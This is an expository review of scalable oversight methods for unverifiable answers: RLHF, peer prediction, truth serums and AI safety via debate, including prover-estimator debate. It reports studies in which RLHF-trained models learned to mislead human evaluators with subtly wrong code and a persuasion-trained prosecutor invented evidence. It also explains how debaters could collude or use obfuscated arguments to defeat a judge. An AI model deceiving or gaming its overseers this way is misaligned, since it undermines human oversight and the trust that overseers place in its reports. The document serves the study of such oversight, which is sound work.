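# Debate, peer prediction, truth serums and scoring rules for getting true answers that cannot be checked

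## Rewarding answers that nobody can check

People often have to reward answers before they can find out whether the answers are true, and sometimes they never find out. An editor relies on reviewers' opinions of a paper, and a drug company relies on patients' accounts of side effects. Developers of AI systems face the same difficulty when a model's work is too long or too hard for their staff to inspect. A question is *unverifiable* if the supervisor cannot obtain its true answer by the time rewards are due. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, list several reasons this can happen: there may be no objective outcome, the outcome may be visible only to the agent answering, it may depend on the reports themselves, or it may arrive too late to motivate anyone.

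Two fields work on the problem. Economists and computer scientists call it information elicitation without verification, and look for payment rules under which truthful answers earn the most. AI safety researchers call their version scalable oversight. Their best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a *judge*, the person or weaker model that decides who won. In both fields, an *agent* (the person or AI model that reports an answer for a reward) knows something the supervisor does not, and the supervisor influences the agent mainly through the rule for handing out rewards.

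### What approval rewards

The obvious rule is to reward answers that look good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, does roughly this. People rate or compare outputs, developers fit a reward model that predicts the ratings, and training shifts the language model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the procedure depends on a human's ability to judge the output. The answers people approve are mostly correct when they judge well, but when they judge badly, training still pushes the model toward approval, which incorrect answers can also win.

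Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the arithmetic for one such failure, a model's agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. Suppose the model agrees with probability p before training. Under light training pressure β, that probability changes by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers).

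If raters on average prefer answers that agree with the user, training makes agreement more common, unless the model never agreed to begin with. (Under heavy optimization pressure, the averages give extra weight to the best-rewarded answers, and a few of those can reverse the effect.) The underlying theorem holds for any behaviour, so we can replace "agrees with the user" with "contains a bug the rater will miss". A program with a hidden bug gets the same rating as a correct program, and a better one than a program with an obvious bug. Training therefore makes correct programs and programs with hidden bugs more common by the same factor. Approval is still a somewhat useful signal in this case, but problems arise when a wrong answer can be made to look better than a right one.

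*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people. In a pilot, evaluators checked programs mainly by writing a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available. Students then had ten minutes to judge each program. After the model was trained, they approved about 14 percentage points more of its programs, though the share that were correct barely changed, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed the tests evaluators wrote, and that were harder to read. On questions about long passages, evaluators' false positive rate (how often they accepted a wrong answer) rose by 24 percentage points. These models had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and judges with more time would presumably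 have done better, but supervisors are short of experts with time to judge carefully.

The effect is starker when the reward depends only on persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, rewarding them for how far a second model, playing a juror, moved toward conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so inventions could be counted. Against a juror who started out sceptical, the prosecutor invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after a hundred training steps. Sound arguments also moved the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from inventions. Not all the inventions were lies, since the trained models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications.

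Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that supervisors cannot be certain of getting an honest model just by giving feedback only where they are sure of the answer. For example, a model that learns from an engineer's verdicts on code may come to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. The two policies earn the same reward wherever the engineer is right. If the engineer makes mistakes with a learnable pattern during training, every model that earns the best available reward in all circumstances ends up predicting the engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some later, training may produce either kind of model. This last limit seems to apply to debate and peer prediction too, since they are also forms of feedback on behaviour, but they might reduce the set of cases in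 which a wrong answer earns the reward.

### An opponent, or a second report

The prosecutor in the Old Bailey experiment faced no defence counsel. Debate adds an opponent, a second system rewarded for exposing errors to the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change that no human has time to read. A critic criticises one function, the dispute narrows to the behaviour of a library, and the judge then only has to look up which version of the library is in use.

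The other remedy is to pay each agent according to how its report relates statistically to the other agents' reports, without judging the content. If several agents have looked at the same thing, their reports should be statistically related. Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum work this way. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 such mechanisms in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and advises against using any of them where the supervisor can check the truth, because comparing a report with the truth is better.

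Most of this literature uses the term *payments*. For a person, a payment is money, or points that the person cares about. For a model, it is a number that a developer can use as a training reward or an evaluation score. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses its payments for both. The mathematics is the same in each case, and it shows which reports have the highest expected payment, but not whether agents will find them. People have to understand the rule or trust somebody's account of it, and Lehmann thinks most of the mechanisms are too complicated for that. A model has to reach the honest policy through training, which can end at a different policy.

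### The program reviewers

A small example shows how reports can be related and how a payment can go wrong. Reviewers inspect programs, 10% of which have a serious flaw. Each reviewer notices a warning sign with probability 0.7 if the program is flawed and 0.1 if it is sound. Reviewers work separately, and what they notice is independent given whether the program is flawed.

An agent's *signal* is its private evidence about the answer, here the warning or its absence. A *prior* is a probability held before seeing the signal, such as the 10% chance of a flaw, and a *posterior* is that probability updated after seeing the signal. Agents have a *common prior* if they all start from the same probability model of states and signals, as these reviewers do when they all accept the figures 10%, 0.7 and 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this strong assumption unrealistic for people with different life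 experiences and for models with different training data. An *honest report* gives the agent's actual signal or belief, so a reviewer who noticed a warning writes "warning".

The probability that a program is flawed and a reviewer sees a warning is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the probability that it is sound and the reviewer sees a warning is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A reviewer therefore sees a warning 16% of the time, and the chance of a flaw after a warning is 0.07 / 0.16 = 0.4375. The chance that a second reviewer also sees a warning is the average of the warning rates for flawed and sound programs, weighted by how likely each is after the first warning: 0.4375 × 0.7 + 0.5625 × 0.1 ≈ 0.36. If the first reviewer sees no warning, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.03 / 0.84 ≈ 0.04, and the chance that the second reviewer sees one is about 0.12.

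| First reviewer's signal | How often it occurs | Chance of a flaw | Chance that a second reviewer sees a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| No warning | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The supervisor has to rely on the last column. Nobody can check the flaw, but a reviewer's signal also changes what that reviewer should expect a colleague to report, and the supervisor will see the colleague's report.

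### What counts as an equilibrium

Once a payment depends on other people's reports, the agents are playing a game, and guarantees of honesty vary in strength. A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the others do. A proper scoring rule pays for probability forecasts in such a way that agents maximize their expected payment by reporting their real beliefs. If the supervisor could eventually learn which programs were flawed, such a rule would make honesty dominant, at least for reviewers who care only about their expected payment, because that payment would not depend on their colleagues' reports.

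In a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is best in expectation, given its signal and the others' strategies. Two reviewers are in an honest equilibrium if neither can expect to gain by lying while the other stays honest. This is a weaker guarantee than honesty being best whatever the other reviewer does. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits first and the other responds, as when a programmer submits code knowing that a critic will read it and then choose where to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their debate guarantees in terms of Stackelberg equilibria.

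In an *uninformative equilibrium*, reports do not depend on signals. For example, every reviewer writes "clean" on every form, and anyone who did otherwise would lose money. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is an equilibrium, but the term means little unless the kind of equilibrium is specified.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest way to reward reviewers by comparing their reports is to pay each of them 1 if the reports match and nothing otherwise. Suppose a reviewer has seen a warning and expects the other reviewer to be honest. Writing "warning" earns 0.36 on average and writing "clean" earns 0.64, so the reviewer hides the warning. A larger payment does not help, because it multiplies both figures equally. A reviewer who saw nothing also does best with "clean", which earns 0.88 on average, against 0.12 for "warning".

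Honesty is therefore not a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. It is an equilibrium for both reviewers to report "clean" on every form, which earns each of them 1 every time, compared with an average of about 0.80 if both were honest. The supervisor then hears about none of the flawed programs, whereas with honest reports at least one reviewer would have flagged 91% of them.

The reviewer who hides the warning has understood the evidence. Seeing the warning more than doubled the chance that a colleague would see one too, from 0.16 to 0.36. But 0.36 is still less than half, and a reviewer rewarded for agreement does best by giving the likelier report, however much the signal has shifted the odds. Peer prediction fixes this by rewarding the shift. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) gives the expected reward for reporting y after observing x, when agreement is rewarded, as the probability of y given x. Honesty therefore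 maximizes this reward only when an agent's own observation is also the likeliest one for a peer. Miller and colleagues give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller of excellent reputation. The next buyer will probably be satisfied, so a buyer whose reward depends on agreement keeps quiet. Rewarding agreement thus suppresses rare and surprising reports, which are the worst ones to lose for a supervisor looking for flaws.

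*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) shows that when agents are paid for agreeing, there is an equilibrium in which they report what is common knowledge between them, meaning what each knows, knows the other knows, and so on. For example, two players labelling a picture of a woodcock may both type "bird". The program reviewers cannot see each other's signals, so their only common knowledge is the prior, under which the most likely report is "clean".

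The same paper has two results that apply beyond agreement payments. No mechanism without verification can guarantee a strict equilibrium (one where any deviation leaves the agent worse off) that reveals more than common knowledge, unless its designer makes assumptions about how the agents' information is structured. Virtually every such mechanism also has uninformative equilibria. A designer who wants private signals therefore has to make such assumptions, and the agents may still settle on an uninformative equilibrium instead of the honest one.

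### Belief, informativeness and truth

Even if a payment rule makes reviewers honest, what the supervisor learns depends on the question. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. Suppose the supervisor asks, "Does this program have a serious flaw, yes or no?" A reviewer who saw a warning puts the chance at 0.44 and honestly answers "no". A reviewer who saw nothing puts it at 0.04 and also answers "no", so the answers don't show who saw a warning. Asking whether the reviewer saw a warning, or asking for a probability, would distinguish them.

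Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, would count some cases of this sort as dishonest. They argue that a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest if she is less informative than the exchange requires. In their example, taken from an older study of lying, a woman's new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully replies that the ex has been ill for a fortnight, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Their view may well be the better account of what "dishonest" ordinarily means, but for designing payments it is more useful to separate sincerity from informativeness, because a payment rule can produce sincere answers that are uninformative.

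With AI models, researchers must also decide what counts as a belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. It then measures honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing those beliefs with the facts. This works only if the model has a stable answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. Peer prediction avoids inspecting beliefs, but its theorems still assume that each model has a signal to report.

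Even sincere and informative reports can leave the supervisor wrong. If two reviewers both honestly report a warning, the chance of a flaw is about 84%, so roughly one in six such programs is sound. If one reports a warning and the other reports "clean", the chance of a flaw is 21%. More reviewers would reduce the uncertainty, but only because the example assumes that their mistakes are independent. If they had all learned to overlook the same kind of bug, the supervisor could learn little more from a hundred honest reports of "clean" than from one.

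Debate is designed more directly to lead the supervisor to the right conclusion. A debater may argue for a side it believes is false. This is not a flaw in the protocol as long as the judge reaches the right answer. In a typical peer prediction theorem, honest reporting is an equilibrium, but an honest report can still be mistaken. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, count a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

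## How debate turns a small check into a reward

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game with five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The reward is *zero-sum*, meaning that one agent gains exactly what the other loses, so each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

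The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both agents can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did. The debate is necessary only during training, because once the model has learned to open with answers that hold up in a debate, users can take its opening answer without running one.

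In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This keeps debates short, since they follow a single line of argument instead of covering every reason for and against every destination.

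The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim is true, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium (where neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone) both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Both agents can defend the same answer, so neither has to argue for a false one. But the reward has to stay zero-sum, because if the judge rewarded both agents whenever both seemed honest, they could collude on lies that fit together, and neither would gain by exposing the other.

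### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show which questions a weak judge could answer. They modeled the judge as a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this program can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent may give it evidence to check, it can answer those in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs.

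Adding an opponent lets the judge settle harder questions. In a debate with two statements, Alice wins if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y from Bob, the judge sides with her. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and counting exponentially many objects when a computer can check each one quickly.

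The paper's counting example uses the primes in a huge range, but the debate works the same way on a small one. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Bob challenges |
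|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 9, 0 at 10 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 9 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, and Bob wins. The judge only had to check some addition and test one number. Alice's halves must add up to her total, so a false total always leaves at least one false half for Bob to challenge. If she had given the true total, six, and split it honestly, every challenge would have ended at a number she had described correctly. The full tree has 31 claims, and the dispute passed through five of them. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

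### What the judge and the debaters have to get right

The judge's one check has to be correct. Alice decides which half carries her surplus prime, so she decides where the debate ends. She would have won against a judge who believed that 9 was prime. A judge who is right about 99% of small questions can still reach the wrong verdict in every debate that a liar can steer to the other 1%. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theory on debate treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question put to it.

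Irving and colleagues expect debate to work above some threshold of judging skill, but they don't know whether people reach it. They worry about *belief bias*, which is judging an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and about long proofs where the judge must check a step without understanding its terms. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the general worry about human judges. In its study, 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and rhetoric aimed at known biases moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it.

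Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. It shows that for some problems, the best learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force on the order of k × d mistakes, even if the debaters cooperate. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes when k is large.

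Debate also requires a lot of the debaters. Bob has to know the true count in each half, which is easy up to 16 but hopeless for numbers hundreds of digits long, so the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computation. They also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Having a model debate itself meets this second requirement.

The theorem guarantees only that winning strategies exist, and training still has to find them. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to catch lies, so one of them can win by lying again. Lechner and colleagues construct a small example of a different failure. Some arguments are irrefutable, so if the responder tries to minimize its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, including one that never refutes anything. A proposer that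 starts with a wrong answer and a refutable argument then keeps winning and never changes its answer. This happens a quarter of the time in their example. Counting only the losses that the responder could have avoided fixes the problem in this example.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers found countermeasures for most of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited the debater. *Cross-examination* counters this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved when the statement was made. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so an answer that contradicts the debater's later claims exposes the dishonesty.

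They had no countermeasure for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is an error but neither can find it. In their example, x is the product of two very large secret primes. Both debaters can quickly learn that x is composite (not prime) by running the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors.

Alice claims that x is prime anyway. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, from their paper on prover-estimator debate, she divides the numbers from 1 to x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor (other than 1 and x themselves). She can do this without knowing where the factors are. Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he cannot tell which. If he could reliably pick an interval with a factor, he could ask Alice to divide it, pick again, and go on until he had the factor itself.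 For RSA-2048, a well-known 617-digit test number, this would take about two thousand rounds of halving, but RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to factor numbers of this kind. If Bob guesses, he will almost certainly pick an interval without a factor, where everything Alice says is true.

If the judge takes Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob can say the same about any long, correct argument. If she insists that Bob find the error, a dishonest Alice wins. An honest argument and an obfuscated one look nearly the same to the judge, because every step she checks in the first is right and so is almost every step in the second.

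Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that an error in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Their physics debates were harder to resolve. Two honest arguments had around 30 steps each when less than half expanded. The largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to rule for the honest side.

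They also explain how a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats with new claims. After enough rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has many false claims to build on.

This greatly limits what debate can do in theory. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. An argument is then safe to rely on if it is small enough for the debaters to search, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. Prover-estimator debate, which the next section explains, relies on robustness.

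### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead keeps the argument small enough to search. Alice writes out every step of a procedure that both debaters know. Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge checks whether that step follows from the earlier steps it uses, and Alice wins if it does.

Bob can find an error by carrying out the procedure himself and looking for the first place where Alice's version differs from his. If the procedure has T steps, each honest debater needs computation of order T log T. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The protocol is *doubly efficient* because the work stays manageable for both the honest debaters and the judge.

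Alice's trick with the intervals no longer works, because she would have to write out a test of every possible factor, and RSA-2048 has about 10^308 candidates up to its square root. She could write out a run of the Miller–Rabin test instead, but Bob can repeat it. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. In Li and colleagues' terms, honesty is a dominant strategy here, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium.

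Many steps need a human opinion, on which people differ. The 2023 paper therefore gives each question a probability that a person would answer "yes". This creates an opening for Alice, who can shade every probability by an amount too small to detect and let the errors add up. To limit the damage, the protocol requires the procedure to be *K-Lipschitz*. If somebody changes the probabilities of the human answers, then

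change in the probability of a final "yes" < K × largest change in the probability of any one human answer.

Suppose a conclusion needs 100 separate judgements to all come out "yes", and each is certain to do so. If the probability of each "yes" drops to 99%, the chance of reaching the conclusion falls to 0.99^100, or about 37%. Lowering each judgement's probability by one percentage point has lowered the conclusion's probability by about 63 points, so K must be more than 63. K is smaller when the conclusion depends less on each individual judgement.

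Alice now has to state a probability at each uncertain step. The debaters then jointly generate a random number, which neither can rig, and use it to choose the answer with that probability before continuing. Bob can stop the debate at any step, and the supervisor then asks human raters that question repeatedly. In the paper's example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, leaves out a study, and says there is a 3/4 chance that a rater would find it clearly flawed. If Bob stops the debate there, Alice wins only if the share of raters who find the study clearly flawed is close to 3/4.

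The judge needs on the order of K² human judgements, and the debaters need on the order of K² × T log T steps of computation. The number of judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but debate saves human effort only if K² is well below T. If all 100 judgements must be "yes", asking people about every step would take fewer judgements. The protocol accepts a true claim at least 3/5 of the time and a false one at most 2/5 of the time, and the supervisor can widen that gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

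The proof uses a constant number of human judgements, but that constant is very large. Even with K = 1, it requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof is about how the required work grows, and a practical version could presumably manage with far fewer ratings.

The bigger drawback is that somebody has to write out the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in the prover-estimator paper that, for a large code change, the coding model would have to document how and why every piece works, whereas recursive debate expands only the part in dispute. Some knowledge may not come with such an argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step, and a model that has learned from data could be in the same position. The protocol allows for raters who disagree with each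 other, but the 2023 paper leaves open what happens when they are consistently wrong.

### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the minimum number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. Their main result is that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on n. So a judge who reads a tiny part of the debate can decide every problem that a judge who reads all of it could.

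The proof also relies on pointing to one bad step. Suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs, which take three more. For a circuit of a million gates, the total is about 23 bits. In a longer debate, Alice can write out the judge's reasoning about the debate in the same way, and Bob can point to one step of it.

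The judge can't do much better. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to reach all n positions, which takes at least log₂ n reads. Choosing positions at random and accepting an error rate of up to one third saves at most three reads.

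The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only about 20 reads, however complex the problem. That seems too strong, because 20 is the minimum for an input of that size. By the paper's upper bound, a circuit with 10^18 gates, the cube of the input length, could need about 63 reads. That is still very few, but the theorem only counts bits and doesn't measure how hard it is for a person to judge what they mean.

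The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computation, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds when their computation is limited, or for debates between real language models. If the circuit is small enough, Bob can find the bad gate by computing every value himself, but he has no such method for PSPACE problems in general, and Alice can obfuscate again.

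## Debate protocols for debaters with limited computation

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to name the false step and can't find it. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in July 2026, removes that requirement. Alice, the *prover*, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice then tries to show that his probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare him to a code reviewer who can't point to a bug but can tell that one is likely, and asks for more tests.

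### Betting on the direction of an error

Alice first answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw turns his probability into a "yes" or a "no", and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
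2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true", says how the subclaims settle the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Random draws from those probabilities mark each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the marks into a result for the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
5. Alice receives her reward and picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

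The rounds count down from k = d to k = 0. The reward in each is

Alice's reward = (1/ρ)^k × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability).

The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. In the last round nobody splits the current claim, and the judge's ruling on it replaces the drawn result.

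On average, the drawn result equals the probability that Bob's new estimates imply for the claim. So until the judge rules, Alice is betting that Bob's new estimates will contradict his earlier one, and she has to say in which direction before she sees them.

### Why the stakes grow

If ρ = 4 and d = 3, the opening reward is worth 1/256, and the rounds are worth 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the right answer is "yes", Alice says so, and Bob lies by giving it a probability of 20%. His error is 0.8, which lowers Alice's opening reward by 0.8/256, or about 0.003.

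To avoid contradicting himself in the first round, Bob must give estimates for the subclaims that also imply about 20%. With ρ = 4, the error in a claim is at most four times the largest error in its subclaims, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong by at least 0.2. Alice knows the answers, so she picks that subclaim, and Bob has the same problem in the next round.

| Round | Stake | Bob's smallest possible error about the current claim | What he loses if the truth comes out here |
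|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/64 | 0.8 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

Wherever Bob gives up the lie, he loses at least 0.0125, four times what he gained from it. He can shrink his error by a factor of ρ each round, so the stakes have to grow by the same factor. If the stakes were the same in every round, he would gain 0.8 at the start and lose only 0.0125 at the end.

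### Why hiding an error gains almost nothing

Now suppose Alice is the liar. She splits a false claim into ten subclaims, which must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which.

Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. That gives each subclaim a probability of 90%, and it still implies that the main claim is false, so he hasn't contradicted himself. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and Bob was wrong by only 0.1, so the truth earns her 0.1 of the stake. The other time it costs her 0.9. Her average gain is

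0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

and saying "too high" does no better. With q subclaims, Bob's doubt about each one is 1/q. If Alice hides the error again in the next round, his doubt about each new subclaim is only about 1/q².

Most obfuscated arguments are less symmetrical than this. The general proof uses *indistinguishability*, which means that Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. He may be badly wrong about a particular subclaim, as long as Alice can't predict which one or in which direction.

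### What the theorems guarantee

The *completeness* theorem covers an honest Alice. If she can answer the question and every subclaim she creates, and her argument is stable enough, then against any Bob, however powerful,

Alice's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

The *soundness* theorem covers any Alice, including one whose arguments are unstable or obfuscated. For each strategy she might use, there is a Bob who ensures that

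Alice's average reward < (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The slack η can be as small as we like, if Bob has enough computation.

Together these limit how often Alice answers wrongly when she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. If she answers some questions wrongly, she gives up part of the reward she could have had by being honest. Suppose the slack is ε/ρ^(d+1) and both debaters play within about that much of their best. Then Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly in every such Stackelberg equilibrium. Of the 5ε, 2ε allows for the rare questions on which the completeness conditions fail, ε for Bob's slack and 2ε for imperfect play. If ε is 1%, she answers more than 95% of the questions correctly.

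This result relies on small rewards. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can be sure of an average reward of only 1/256 of the final round's stake, or about 0.4%. The 95% guarantee holds only if Bob's slack is at most 1/25,600.

That takes a lot of computation. For questions of length n, the size of Bob's strategy grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where each step may also call on Alice's strategy. The exponential comes from the q subclaims having 2^q possible combinations of answers, since Bob has to give a probability for every one. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about 65,000, so the protocol is practical only if each split produces a handful of subclaims.

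The theorem also doesn't give a way to find this Bob. In the proof, he starts with equal probabilities for every combination. Each step finds a test, built from Alice's strategy, that distinguishes his estimates from the truth, and then corrects his estimates. His final strategy is fairly small because he needs only a limited number of corrections, but each correction requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure in practice. Training would have to reach a similar Bob some other way.

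As in the original game, Bob also has to be about as capable as Alice, so the two should be the same model or similar models.

### Stable and fragile arguments

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, at every split, errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims satisfy

error in the claim's probability ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim's probability.

This resembles the K-Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate, but applies to one split at a time. ρ is q if a claim needs all q of its subclaims, and much smaller if the claim needs only a majority and has one by a wide margin.

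The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's first definition of stability. The first definition measured errors in conditional probabilities, which are Bob's estimates for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The revision uses marginal probabilities, his estimates for each subclaim taken alone, but Bob's errors can be correlated in ways these don't show. Suppose a claim holds if a majority of 99 papers support it, and all of them do. If Bob says there is a 10% chance that all 99 are wrong together, he is off by only 0.1 on each paper, but he is also off by 0.1 on the claim. If he had treated the papers as independent, with the same 10% doubt about each, he would have given the claim almost no chance of being false.

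The first version also required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of that version, gives an example in which Bob believes each subclaim with 90% confidence and should therefore believe the main claim with perhaps 95%. Beth Barnes objected in the comments that this excludes any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The revised definition allows such arguments but guarantees the honest prover a smaller reward. A proof that splits into ten necessary parts three times has ρ = 10, so the guaranteed reward falls to 1/10,000.

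Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful, not to be safe. If an honest argument is fragile, Bob can defeat it by casting slight doubt on many subclaims, and the supervisor misses a correct answer but doesn't accept a false one. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. This seems right, since the honest physics arguments in her experiments were long and sensitive to small doubts, and a supervisor would want help with questions like these.

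Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a fragile argument has a stable version whenever its basic claims have enough independent pieces of evidence, because the debaters can then take majority votes. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and a judge may not be able to tell whether three pieces of evidence share a flaw. Votes over many pieces of evidence also need a large q, which makes Bob's task much harder. With 99 papers, the factor 2^(3q) has 90 digits.

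### Sampling a subclaim

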